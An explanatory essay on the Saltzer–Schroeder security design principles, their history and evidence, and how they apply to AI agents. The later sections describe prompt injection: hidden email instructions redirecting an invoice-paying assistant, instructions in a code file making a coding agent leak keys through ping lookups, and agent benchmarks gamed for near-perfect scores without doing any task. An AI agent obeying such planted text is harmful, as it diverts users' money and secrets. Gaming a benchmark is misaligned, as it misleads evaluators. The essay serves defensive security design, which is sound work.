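# The Saltzer–Schroeder security design principles and their use for AI systems

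## The ten principles of 1975 and the reasons given for them

The Saltzer–Schroeder principles are ten guidelines for designing the parts of a computer system that control who may use what. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published them in 1975 in a tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Eight came from experience with computers. They begin with economy of mechanism, fail-safe defaults, complete mediation and open design, and continue with separation of privilege, least privilege, least common mechanism and psychological acceptability. The other two, work factor and compromise recording, came from analysts of physical security, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought they applied to computers only imperfectly. Security courses still teach the list, and researchers now apply it to AI systems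 that read mail and spend money on a user's behalf.

The paper concerns protection mechanisms, the hardware or software that decides and enforces who or what may use which resource. A security policy defines what is permitted. In one of the paper's examples, an airline lets reservation agents make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names they can supply, and lets boarding agents also print the full passenger list for their own flights. The airline might deny reservation agents the power to print lists so that a police request for one has to go to the right level of management. These rules are the policy, and the code that refuses a reservation agent's request for the list is the mechanism. The airline could enforce a bad rule perfectly, or write a good rule into a program with a security flaw.

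### Shared machines and intruders with accounts

Early computers mostly ran one job at a time, so operators could isolate each job and secure its data as needed before loading the next. This was no longer possible with time-sharing, in which a computer switches rapidly among many people at terminals and keeps several of their programs in memory together. Each person seems to have the machine to themselves, but only software and a few hardware registers separate one user's files from another's. Saltzer and Schroeder both worked on Multics, one of the most ambitious time-sharing systems, which MIT began in the 1960s with Bell Laboratories and General Electric and which Honeywell later sold.

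The US Air Force had run into the consequences by 1972, when the consultant James Anderson wrote up an expert panel's findings in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. Until then the Air Force had mostly cleared every user of a machine to the level of the most secret data on it, and guarded the perimeter. This practice was expensive, and the panel thought secure shared systems might cut the cost of running computers that handled classified data by 20 to 40 percent. The practice also ruled out sharing one machine between cleared and uncleared users, which several commands wanted to do. Guarding the perimeter of such a machine is little help, because the attacker already has an account and, often, permission to write programs.

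One could reply that every time-sharing system already had to protect itself from programs with bugs, and so must be secure. Anderson took up this reply in the study's second volume and rejected it. The systems of the day gave limited protection against accidents and virtually none against a person trying to get in. Saltzer and Schroeder drew the same line. They left out of their definition of protection any feature that a user can deliberately bypass, however well it prevents mistakes, and they called it the biggest complication of a shared machine that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. Such a person might read what he should not, change it, or stop others from using it. (Their examples of the last kind run from crashing the system to firing a bullet into the computer.)

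### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

Anderson's panel proposed a remedy that still organises the field. A reference monitor is a component that stands between programs and everything they might use, and checks every request against the policy. One can picture the policy as a grid with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and in each cell the permitted actions, such as reading or writing. Anderson set three requirements for any working version:

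- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs on every request, without exception.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The reason for the first requirement is obvious. The second matters because any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus and then has to meet the other two requirements. The third matters because the system's security depends entirely on the monitor, so there are no grounds for certifying the system unless someone can establish that the monitor works in all cases.

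The panel applied these requirements to a real product, Honeywell's 635 computer with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory, much as a reference monitor would. But programs had to call GCOS III for input or output, and most of GCOS III ran with the memory check switched off, so the check did not always run. If GCOS III itself were counted as the monitor, the monitor would contain between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Penetration teams had also broken into GCOS III several times.

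The related term "trusted computing base" came into use a few years later. A 1979 specification by the research organisation MITRE defined it as all of an operating system's access control mechanisms. The term now usually has a broader meaning, covering every part of a system that must work correctly for the system to be secure. On the Honeywell machine, this included most of the operating system, because a mistake anywhere in code that runs unchecked can expose every user's data. Designers therefore try to keep the trusted computing base small and to arrange the rest of the system so that its failures do not compromise security.

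### A negative requirement, and no method for meeting it

Building a large system that met Anderson's requirements was difficult. Saltzer and Schroeder attributed the difficulty to the goal of preventing all unauthorized use, which they called a negative kind of requirement. A programmer can show that a payroll program prints the right cheque by running it and looking at the cheque, but to show that no unauthorized person can ever read the salary file, the programmer would have to think of every way somebody might try.

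According to Saltzer and Schroeder, in all the penetration exercises against many general-purpose systems, users had succeeded in writing programs that reached information they had no right to. Anderson knew of no attempt by a "tiger team", a group hired to break in, that had failed. He added that a failed attempt would leave the system's security unknown, since the team might have lacked skill.

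Designers needed a method of building software that systematically excludes flaws. Researchers were working on this, but in 1975 no complete method existed for large general-purpose systems, so Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles instead. They claimed only that following the principles tends to reduce the number and seriousness of flaws. They gave reasons and examples for each principle, but no measurements.

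### The eight principles

Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. This is good advice for any engineering, but Saltzer and Schroeder gave a reason specific to protection. Users notice and report ordinary bugs, but they don't notice a bug that opens an improper path to a file, because they never try improper paths in their normal work. Finding such a bug requires inspecting the software line by line and physically examining the hardware, which is feasible only if there is not much to inspect.

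Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses any access that nobody has expressly permitted. Engineers now call a list of what is permitted, with everything else refused, an allowlist, and the reverse a denylist. The principle favors allowlists because omissions from them are more likely to be noticed. A legitimate user missing from an allowlist is locked out and complains, and somebody corrects the list, whereas an intruder missing from a denylist gets in, quite possibly without anyone noticing. Large systems also contain objects to which nobody has given enough thought, and refusing access to these is safer. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, through which outsiders cannot enter.

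Complete mediation requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder called this the primary underpinning of a protection system, and it is close to Anderson's second requirement. They applied it to start-up, recovery after a crash, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. It also requires a foolproof way of identifying who is making each request. They were wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because an employee who loses his authority at noon keeps his access if the system still relies on a check from nine o'clock.

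Open design holds that security should depend on keeping keys or passwords secret, rather than the design, because they are easier to protect and change. Reviewers can then study the mechanism without weakening it, and sceptical customers can check for themselves that it is good enough for their purposes. Keeping the design secret is also unrealistic for a system that many people own. Saltzer and Schroeder noted in a footnote that people used to military security generally agreed that a mechanism should not rely on an attacker's ignorance, but that some would still have kept the design secret, because secrecy makes an attack harder and especially raises the risk of detection.

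Separation of privilege means requiring two keys for access instead of one. A bank's safe-deposit box opens only with two keys, and a nuclear weapon fires only if two different people each give the correct command. The weapon is an example of the two-person rule, which requires two people to each approve an action before it can happen. Two keys add very little protection if one person holds both, but when different people, programs or organisations hold them, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to gain access.

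The principle of least privilege is that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the possible interactions among privileged programs, and leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. The paper's example is the military rule of "need to know", under which even an officer with a high clearance may read only the files his work requires.

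The principle of least common mechanism is to minimise the machinery that many users share and all depend on. Information may leak from one user to another through any shared part, especially one that stores values for several users. Each shared part also has to satisfy the most demanding user. For example, a designer could put a new function in the supervisor, the privileged core of the operating system that serves everyone, or in a library, from which each user runs it as though it were his own program. Saltzer and Schroeder advised using the library, because a user who distrusts the function can then replace it or do without it, and a mistake in it need not harm him.

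The last of the eight, psychological acceptability, is that the interface should be easy enough for users to apply the protection correctly and routinely. It should also match their own idea of what they want to protect. Users who have to translate that idea into a very different technical language will make errors, which the mechanism will then enforce.

### The two that apply imperfectly

Work factor is the effort needed to defeat a mechanism, which the designer should compare with the resources of a likely attacker. It is sometimes easy to calculate. There are 26⁴, or 456,976, possible passwords of four letters. A person typing one guess every five seconds would need about 26 days nonstop to try them all, while a computer testing a million a second would finish in under half a second. So whether the password is adequate depends on the attacker. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that the work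 factor of many computer mechanisms cannot be estimated reliably, because attackers defeat them by waiting for a hardware failure or finding a programming error rather than by systematic trial.

Compromise recording is meant to ensure that if a breach happens, the owner finds out. The paper's example is an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can easily get at the papers, but only by damaging the cabinet, which the next user will notice. Knowing about a breach can be useful because the owner can respond to it. For example, a commander who learns that the enemy has his plan can draw up another. Many computers of the time recorded when someone last used each file, which could also help the owner discover a breach. But breaking into a computer usually causes no physical damage, and a clever intruder can alter the records.

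### Where the list came from, and how firmly its authors held it

Much of the list came from Multics. In a July 1974 article on protection in that system, Saltzer gave five principles behind its design: base access on permission, check every access for current authority, do not keep the design secret, grant the least privilege, and make the human interface natural and easy to use. All five reappeared in 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder added economy of mechanism, separation of privilege and least common mechanism. They credited fail-safe defaults to a 1965 suggestion by E. L. Glaser, who later chaired the Air Force panel, and credited Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that the two-key rule was relevant to computers. They added that many such ideas had spread by word of mouth, which made their history hard to get right.

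Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the principles "serve best as warnings" rather than as absolute rules. A violation is a symptom of possible trouble, and the designers should review the design until they are sure that they have dealt with the trouble or that it is unimportant. For example, remembering the results of authority checks is in tension with complete mediation, but a designer may reasonably do it if every change of authority also updates the remembered results.

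The principles can conflict. Requiring a second key, as separation of privilege recommends, adds mechanism to inspect, which goes against economy of mechanism, and makes the system more bothersome to use, which goes against psychological acceptability. The list does not rank the principles to settle such conflicts, and over the following fifty years engineers adopted some of them far more readily than others.

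### An assistant that reads email and pays invoices

People now apply these principles to AI systems built on trained models. A trained model is a neural network whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose trained model on which many products and users depend. An agent is a trained model connected to tools and allowed to choose and carry out its own steps towards a task. It acts on things outside the model, such as files, web pages or payments, through tool calls, which are requests that ordinary software receives and executes. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore treats agents as hybrids of language models and traditional software that inherit the security problems that led to the classical principles.

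A company might use an AI assistant to read its email and pay its invoices. When a bookkeeper tells it to pay whatever invoices came in this week, the model makes a tool call to fetch the messages, and the mail software returns their text. The model picks out a supplier, an amount and an account number from that text, then makes a tool call to the payment service, which sends the money.

Now suppose that one of the messages contains a sentence telling the assistant to pay a different account. If the assistant obeys, this is prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads makes it follow someone other than its user. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one run of text and predicts what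 comes next, with no built-in boundary between the two. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, and a candidate who hides an order to approve him in his CV. Older attacks that passed off data as commands, such as those on databases, have a proper fix, because a database can keep the two apart. He doubts that prompt injection will ever have one.

Criminals have already tried the invoice version of this attack. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that the email security company Sublime Security observed on October 22, 2026. The messages went mostly to financial controllers and carried false invoices for about $88,000, with a discount about to expire and a made-up chain of earlier replies. They looked like ordinary invoice fraud to a human reader, but they also contained hidden instructions that an email agent could read. *Indirect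 Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

Anderson's malicious user needed an account on the machine, whereas whoever sends the false invoice needs only the company's email address. This is because the agent already holds the bookkeeper's authority to pay, and every request that reaches the payment service comes from a legitimate source.

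The company could apply least privilege in two places. The first is the ordinary software around the model. The payment service could refuse to pay any account that is not on a list of approved suppliers, or any sum over $5,000, whatever the model requests. Programmers can read and check that rule, and it would block an $88,000 invoice whatever the hidden text says. The second place is the model itself. The company could train or instruct it to take orders only from the bookkeeper and to treat everything in an email as information. That rule would exist as a tendency in the model's behaviour rather than as a line of code. Testers can sample the behaviour, but they cannot read through the rule the way Saltzer and Schroeder expected reviewers to read a mechanism.

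Both measures are safeguards, meaning anything intended to stop an AI system from causing or assisting harm, but they justify very different degrees of confidence. David C wants designers to put more weight on safeguards outside the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, goes further and places the model outside the trusted computing base. On this view, the software around an agent should be designed without assuming that the model will behave well, just as an operating system is designed without assuming that about the programs it runs. A well-behaved model leaves that software with less to prevent, but security must not depend on the model's good behaviour alone. The paper's evidence is that persistent attackers have kept getting past defences built into models, first in image recognition and then in language.

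The outer checks are also limited, as the same paper acknowledges, because enforcing a policy does not show that the policy captures what the user meant. An approved supplier who bills $4,900 for work he never did will pass both of the payment service's tests. Catching him requires reading the invoice and knowing what the company ordered, and in this example the company has left the reading to the model.

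## How the principles fared in fifty years of security practice

Engineers have been able to apply the Saltzer–Schroeder principles to ordinary software since 1975. A payment service that pays only approved suppliers, for example, follows their advice. Engineers adopted some of the principles almost everywhere and largely gave up on others. Few people have measured how following a principle affects the number or seriousness of a system's flaws.

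### What the textbooks kept

Richard Smith, a security consultant and teacher, reviewed 12 information security textbooks from the previous ten years while looking for one for an introductory course. He reported in a 2012 article that most of them avoided listing principles, including some with "principles" in the title, though almost all named least privilege. The few that discussed design principles specifically mostly used the 1975 list. From this review and his knowledge of current products, Smith judged that five of the eight principles still thrive and that the field has ignored or abandoned the other three.

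The five are least privilege, open design, fail-safe defaults, separation of privilege and least common mechanism. The sudo command in Unix and User Account Control in Windows apply least privilege by letting people take on an administrator's powers for one task instead of holding them all day. Fail-safe defaults is often called "deny by default", and separation of privilege is often called "segregation of duties".

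Smith thought people followed least common mechanism mostly by accident. Through the 1980s, computers cost so much that users who distrusted each other had to share them, but prices then fell until sharing cost more than using separate machines. A success like this can reverse when the economics change. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) had already noticed companies renting out applications and storage on shared servers, much as the designers of Multics had planned in 1965.

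Economy of mechanism is the first of the three neglected principles, and Smith attributes its neglect to the lack of a market for simplicity. Companies sell new versions by adding features, which makes the system more complex, and much free software goes through the same cycle. Karger and Schell report that the privileged core of Multics took up about 628 kilobytes in 1973, which people then considered very large. By 2002, a security module for Linux and its example policy took up an estimated 1,767 kilobytes, not counting Linux itself. They warn that these figures are quite inexact.

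Smith calls complete mediation sensible but obsolete. A company may want to block malicious email, but a message passes through a packet filter, a virus scanner and a spam filter, and none of these has enough information to make the whole decision. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the 1975 principle requires a check on every access but doesn't require one device to do all the checking. Smith also says that operating systems still tend to follow the principle for file permissions, although a system may ignore a change in permissions once a program has the file open.

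In Smith's view, psychological acceptability carries more weight than it once did but is often sacrificed to reduce costs. Experts have told people for decades to choose passwords that are hard to guess and never to share or reuse them, but many people still ignore this advice. The screens for setting file permissions are also hard to use, because a user has to understand the existing permissions in detail to predict what a change will do.

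The two principles that Saltzer and Schroeder doubted have become standard practice. Advice on password complexity and encryption key length is based on work factor, and compromise recording is now done with event logs, which Smith considers essential to every secure system. Some of the original doubts still hold. Guessing a key and scanning a network for a weak server are both trial-and-error searches, but Smith notes that the effort they take is hard to compare.

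Citations don't reliably show how far the list has spread. *SoK* (2024), a review of 148 papers on secure defaults, the earliest from the late 1990s, found the names Saltzer and Schroeder together in only about seven percent of them. The 1975 paper may be less well known than its admirers think, or its ideas may be so familiar that researchers no longer think to cite it.

### The Orange Book and later lists

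In the 1980s the US Department of Defense published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, called the Orange Book after the color of its cover, which defined classes of security for computer products. It included most of the 1975 principles. According to Karger and Schell, a set of security additions to Multics became the main worked example for B2, one of the more demanding classes, and Multics passed the B2 evaluation in 1985.

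Honeywell shipped those additions to every Multics customer, so every application developer had to make their software work with them. Other manufacturers offered similar controls as an option, generally aiming at a much weaker Orange Book class, and many application developers never learned the option existed. Engineers built a few systems to the highest class, A1, but the large vendors mostly ignored their techniques. The vendors said customers would not pay for high security, and customers said no mainstream product had offered it.

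Committees also tried to replace the 1975 list. In 1991 the US National Research Council recommended drafting a standard set of security principles, and several bodies took up the task. Smith describes the results in *Security Design Principles*, a longer version of his article. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development chose nine headings, including ethics and democracy. An international group issued several versions of its "Generally Accepted System Security Principles" and then apparently ran out of money. In 2001 a team at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tried to be more technical and arrived at 33 principles. One was that organisations should isolate systems open to the public from resources critical to their mission, which a company that depends on internet sales cannot do.

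Saltzer revised the list with his MIT colleague Frans Kaashoek in *Principles of Computer System Design* (Saltzer and Kaashoek, 2009), keeping six of the eight principles largely unchanged. They still called complete mediation the primary underpinning of security, three years before Smith called it obsolete. Their security principles do not include separation of privilege, which Smith counts as thriving.

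They also added or reworded four:

- "Minimize secrets" advises designers to rely on few secrets, because secrets leak and somebody then has to replace them. Smith mentions a fighter jet project of the late 1990s that needed dozens of separately managed encryption keys, which became a management nightmare.
- "Adopt sweeping simplifications" accepts that modern systems are complex, and asks designers to reduce the number of mechanisms that have to be right.
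- "Least astonishment" replaces psychological acceptability, and is easier to satisfy. Passwords annoy people but no longer surprise them.
- "Design for iteration" tells designers to assume that they will make errors, and to go back over their assumptions whenever somebody finds a hole.

Compromise recording is not one of their named principles, but they require a tamper-proof log of every decision to grant or refuse access.

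Saltzer and Kaashoek also explain why so much software does not follow the principles, which were published before personal computers existed. The Internet's designers considered protecting messages with cryptography but left it out because encryption in software was too slow, encryption hardware was too expensive, and the US government restricted exports. The omission did little harm at first because most early users were academics who cooperated. Makers of personal computers left out protection to keep prices down, which was acceptable while each machine had one user and no network. Once strangers could reach these machines, designers had to hurriedly add security to systems planned without it.

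### Breaking into Multics

Five of the principles came from Multics, so attacks on Multics are a partial test of them. The Air Force wanted to know whether its Pentagon data centre could let users with Secret and Top Secret clearances share one Multics machine. Honeywell had turned down a proposal to improve the system's security, saying it was already secure enough. Two Air Force officers, Karger and Schell, tried to break in and reported the results in *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974).

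Karger and Schell found weaknesses in the hardware, software and operating procedures of Multics, and did not look for more than one of each kind. They forged a user's identity and reached the password file. They could also use a file and then reset the dates recording its use, through a routine meant for restoring files from backup. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore had good reason to worry about intruders altering records. Karger and Schell put the whole effort at 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time, and thought that a recent computer science graduate with nine months of Multics programming experience could have done it.

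They also planted a harmless trap door, a hidden way into a system, in the development machine at MIT. Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon without noticing. It was discovered during a security audit at General Motors about a year after the report appeared, even though the report contained a hint about it.

The designers knew that Multics had holes. In February 1974 Saltzer sent colleagues, including Schroeder and Schell, *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes*, which covered verified problems that nobody had yet fixed at MIT.

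Karger and Schell nevertheless judged Multics significantly better than other systems of its day, and fit for users who all held at least a Secret clearance. They said its structure let a reviewer pick out the parts that mattered for security, whereas a similar review of IBM's or Honeywell's other large systems would have been endless. This supports the case for economy of mechanism, but it is an expert opinion about a design, since nobody spent the same 257 hours on a rival system and compared the results.

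### Splitting OpenSSH in two

A better test came from OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to a computer over the Internet. Its server needed the machine administrator's full powers throughout each session, so an attacker who exploited a bug anywhere in it could gain those powers. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, divided the server into two processes. One handles all network traffic and has no special powers. The other, called the monitor, keeps the powers and accepts only a short list of requests, which changes as the login proceeds. For example, the network process can have the monitor sign data with the server's secret key, but it cannot obtain the key. The monitor shuts down if it receives a request that is not on the list.

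They called this privilege separation. Despite the similar name, it applies least privilege rather than separation of privilege, which would require a second key to grant access.

To make the change, Provos and colleagues altered about two percent of the existing lines and added seven percent in new code. A typical login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767, a difference within the variation between runs. Afterwards, about two thirds of the code, including outside libraries, ran without special privileges. Provos and colleagues reasoned that if bugs are spread fairly evenly, two thirds of future bugs would no longer give an attacker control of the machine.

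They then examined five serious flaws in earlier versions of OpenSSH and found that the split would have contained all of them. One was in an outside library, so inspecting OpenSSH's own code could not have found it. Some of the flaws were still unknown when they wrote the new version, so they could not have tailored the design to those flaws. This makes the result stronger evidence than most explanations of past breaches, although five flaws is a small sample.

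OpenSSH later made the split mandatory. In 2024 the security company Qualys found a flaw that let an attacker with no account take complete control of many Linux machines. Qualys' *The regreSSHion Bug* describes it as the first of its kind in OpenSSH in nearly two decades. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced the danger to the server's privileged code, which still runs with full powers. The long gap before this flaw is encouraging, but the split does not fully explain it, because OpenSSH's programmers were also inspecting and improving their code during those years.

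### Counting flaws in Linux

The trusted computing base of an ordinary Linux machine includes the whole Linux kernel, the operating system's privileged core. A microkernel keeps only minimal privileged code and runs other services, such as the file system and networking, as separate components. The argument for this design combines economy of mechanism with least privilege. Security engineers had accepted it for decades when Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) wrote in *The Jury Is In* that the benefits of a small trusted computing base "have not been quantified to date".

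microkerneldude's *microkernels really do improve security* (2018), a summary on Heiser's blog, describes a study of 115 Linux flaws that a public catalogue rated as critical. The study assessed what each flaw would have done on a system built around a microkernel. A flaw counted as eliminated if it could no longer affect a hypothetical application that needed the network, storage and a console. An attack through a USB device, for instance, should not matter to a program that uses no USB device. Of the 112 flaws with enough detail to analyse, dividing the system into components would have eliminated 33, or 29 percent. With a microkernel that had been proved correct, the share rose to 40 percent. Nearly all the remaining flaws would have fallen below critical severity.

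This estimate is useful, but it covers only the Linux flaws that would disappear. The researchers could not count the new flaws that programmers would introduce while building the replacement, because that system was hypothetical. Heiser also led the group that developed seL4, the formally verified microkernel they used as their example.

### Experience as evidence

Both studies support the same idea, that less code should hold dangerous powers. They did not examine whether requiring a second key reduces fraud or whether an interface that matches the user's thinking prevents mistakes.

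The main support for the list as a whole is still experience, as Saltzer and Kaashoek acknowledged in 2009. That experience is easy to misread, because an investigator can trace almost any break-in to some principle that the designers neglected. To learn whether neglect causes break-ins, one would also have to count the systems that neglected the principle and came to no harm, and those that followed it and were broken into anyway.

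Multics shows how easily the principles can be fitted to the facts afterwards. Many attacks on later systems have used buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than the memory set aside for it can hold. Karger and Schell found essentially none in the published history of Multics security problems. They partly credited hardware that prevented data from being run as a program, which one could call least privilege. They also credited the language PL/I, which requires the programmer to state a maximum length for every piece of text. The 1975 list has no principle about choosing a language for that reason.

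A direct test would give some design teams the principles, withhold them from others, and compare the results. The closest experiment used security patterns, which are ready-made solutions to recurring problems and so more specific than principles. In *Do security patterns really help designers?* (2015), 32 teams of master's students designed a banking system, some with patterns and some without. The teams liked having the patterns, but the researchers detected no difference between the groups in security or productivity, though with 32 teams they could have missed a modest benefit. *How have we evaluated software pattern application?* (Riaz, Breaux and Williams, 2015) surveyed research on software patterns in general and also found limited evidence of how well they help.

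Without such evidence, Microsoft had to decide whether the principles were worth teaching. Around 2008 Adam Shostack, who worked on the company's secure development process, argued for keeping them in its developer training. His colleagues replied that the principles were imprecise, hard to evaluate, and almost never came up in engineers' design discussions. In *Security Principles in 2023* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2023), he concedes that these were good reasons to stop teaching them. Two experts who apply the principles to the same design may reach very different results. For example, one may think that running a program as an ordinary user satisfies least privilege, while the other also wants the program in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what it can reach.

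Shostack thinks most of the principles have held up well over time, but he ranks least common mechanism and least privilege as the two that have fared worst. Smith counted both among his five successes, but he was asking what the profession still recites and practises, whereas Shostack was asking what engineers can learn and apply. Shostack objects that least common mechanism leads programmers to write their own versions of existing code, even though good code is hard to write. He still teaches the list to master's students because he finds it useful to experienced engineers who can compare several designs.

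In *Saltzer & Schroeder for 2030*, Patnaik, Hallett and Rashid (2024) also want more actionable versions of the principles. They asked the ChatGPT of the time for code to store passwords securely and scored five answers against an established checklist. The average was 3 out of 8. It rose to 5 when they included the checklist in the request, which is unsurprising because the request then contained the scoring criteria. They also asked ChatGPT to assess its code against the 1975 principles. In its assessment, the code followed least privilege and did not need a setting that makes stored passwords harder to crack.

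## What the principles assume, and which assumptions a trained model breaks

The password code that ChatGPT wrote for Patnaik and colleagues was ordinary software, which a reviewer can read line by line. ChatGPT itself is a trained model and breaks some of the assumptions behind the 1975 principles. One way to find those assumptions is to send a request to each kind of system.

Saltzer and Schroeder pictured protection as a wall around each object, with a door and a guard who admits people if something they possess matches something he knows. In a file system, the guard decides whether a user may read a file by looking for the user's name on the file's list. A company that runs a chatbot has to decide whether a request is harmful, for example when somebody asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and it usually leaves much of that decision to a trained model.

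The file guard relies on five assumptions:

- Designers can list the resources and the operations that people perform on them.
- Somebody can state the policy exactly.
- Programmers wrote the mechanism to a specification, and reviewers can check it against that specification.
- Instructions are distinct from data.
- The mechanism behaves predictably.

Saltzer and Schroeder never set these out as a list, but their paper depends on all of them.

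### Listing what to protect

According to Saltzer and Schroeder, a designer must establish what operations people can perform on an object before protecting it. People mainly read and write files, but with a queue of messages they add a message, remove one, or look at one without removing it. If the system treated the queue as an ordinary file, anyone leaving a message would need permission to read and write the whole file, and could therefore read everybody else's messages. Making queues a separate type of object lets the owner give people permission to add messages but not read them.

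A chatbot has essentially one operation, producing text, and the text may be a recipe, a threat or a working program. An agent has named tools, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* still describes its possible actions as open-ended, because the agent can combine tools as it goes and visit any web address.

In one of the paper's cases, the programming agent Claude Code needed a person's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but not for "ping", which checks whether another computer is reachable. Ping first looks up the other computer's address, and the lookup can carry data out, so instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent leak secret keys. The designers had listed the command but missed this effect. A company can avoid much of this trouble by giving an agent only a few narrow tools, but then the agent can do less.

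### Stating the policy

A list of names is an exact policy, but many policies were hard to state even in 1975. Saltzer and Schroeder thought a system's security goal was straightforward only when the system isolated its users completely. Controlled sharing raised policy questions nobody had expected, and attempts to model the military's well-documented secrecy rules became surprisingly complex. Their tutorial also left out rules that depend on a file's contents, such as letting a clerk see only salaries under $15,000.

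"Harmful" is much harder to define. A parent and a poisoner can ask the same question about cleaning products, and the right answer may depend on facts missing from the request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that words like "harmful" and "sensitive" depend too much on context for formal policy languages to express.

Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, described a similar gap for simpler models. Developers want a model to do its task correctly and do nothing else, but nobody knew how to turn that wish into a precise statement. Privacy was an exception, thanks to a definition called differential privacy. Let M be a training procedure, d and d′ two sets of training data that differ in one record, and S any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such d, d′ and S,

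Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. If a hospital trains a model with ε = 0.1, including any one patient's record can make a given result at most about 10.5 percent more likely, because e^0.1 is about 1.105. This holds no matter how skilled the person studying the model is. So designers can state some properties of training exactly and prove them, although this one doesn't tell us whether the model's answers are harmful.

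### Checking the mechanism

The simplest guard in the 1975 paper is hardware that stores the start and length of the memory a program may use and checks that each address falls within that range. A reviewer can compare this check with its specification. Saltzer and Schroeder hoped that researchers would eventually prove whole systems correct, because testing cannot establish that something will never happen.

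When a chatbot refuses a request, reviewers have no written rule to compare with a specification. Papernot explained why the usual tools for checking programs do not directly apply either. Testers of ordinary software often measure the share of a program's lines that their tests run. In a neural network, almost every line runs on every input, so a single question gives nearly full coverage but shows little about what the network has learned. Researchers have tried counting active neurons instead, but the learned logic depends on complex arrangements of many neurons.

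This leaves developers relying heavily on sample cases. Gary McGraw, a software security specialist, told Rik Farrow in an interview about language models that nobody can reach security through attack exercises alone. *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), from McGraw's Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), makes a similar criticism of benchmarks. It cites research from the University of California, Berkeley, that found eight prominent tests of AI agents could be exploited for near-perfect scores without completing a single task. Those tests measured ability rather than security, but a security score could mislead in the same way. Testing is still useful for finding failures and estimating how often ordinary users will encounter them.

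### Keeping instructions apart from data

Nothing written inside a file affects the file guard's decision. If the file contains the sentence "Let O'Hara read this", O'Hara still cannot read it unless his name is on the list. But when a chatbot judges a request, the text of the request also influences the judgement. The person asking about cleaning products can add that he is a nurse, or is writing a novel, and the answer may change, sometimes rightly.

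Saltzer and Schroeder worried about a related problem, the borrowed program. A user who ran someone else's program gave it all his powers, so they recommended running it separately with fewer powers. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, compare prompt injection with a modern version of this problem, in which software loads new code while running. Web browsers do this constantly, but they can check where a script came from and confine it. With an agent, it is hard to establish where an instruction came from, and confinement is either unavailable or depends on the model's own training.

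Designers can't simply forbid agents to follow instructions they find, because agents need some of them, such as those in a tool's manual. An agent summarising a problem report may also sensibly read a second report that the first refers to. Even perfect separation of instructions from data wouldn't stop every attack, since a false account number on an invoice can do harm without being an instruction.

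### Predictable behaviour and the missing security assumption

The file guard gives the same answer every time for the same user and list, unless the hardware fails. A chatbot may give different answers to the same question, because the software usually picks words partly at random. Developers can switch off the randomness, but slightly rewording the question may still change the answer.

Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a monitor that refuses 99 percent of unauthorized requests. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. An attacker with a simple program could make 100 attempts in minutes.

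Security can tolerate chance if the odds of failure are known and small enough. Somebody could open an encrypted file by guessing the key, but each guess at a 128-bit key has one chance in 2^128 of being right. Cryptographers can also state the security assumptions they rely on, for example that nobody has a fast way to factor very large numbers. This assumption is precise enough for other people to try to refute, and their long failure to do so is a reason to trust it.

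*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that traditional trusted components either behave deterministically or have a probability of failure backed by a hard problem that an attacker would first have to solve. A language model offers neither guarantee, so agents have no clear security assumption to rely on. "The model will not obey instructions in an email" doesn't identify a hard problem for the attacker. Developers hope it is true, but attackers have already found exceptions.

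### Earlier attempts to apply the list

Abadi, Erlingsson and colleagues applied the 1975 principles to machine learning in 2017, before chatbots became common, and discussed the work with Schroeder. Their paper, *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems*, uses the principles to review two ways of protecting the people in a model's training data. One method adds random noise during training. The other trains many models on separate portions of the data and has them vote on labels for the examples that a final model learns from.

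Abadi and colleagues found fail-safe defaults and separation of privilege difficult to apply, because both methods give the same access to everyone who asks. Psychological acceptability was more useful and helped inspire the voting method. If 100 models trained on different pictures all call something a cat, someone who knows no mathematics can still see that the answer probably did not depend on any one training picture.

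Papernot, who had worked on that review, went through all ten principles the following year. He suggested changes to the software around the model, such as cutting off a system's access to its training data after training, and to the model's behaviour, such as withholding low-confidence predictions. He acknowledged that attackers can manipulate confidence too.

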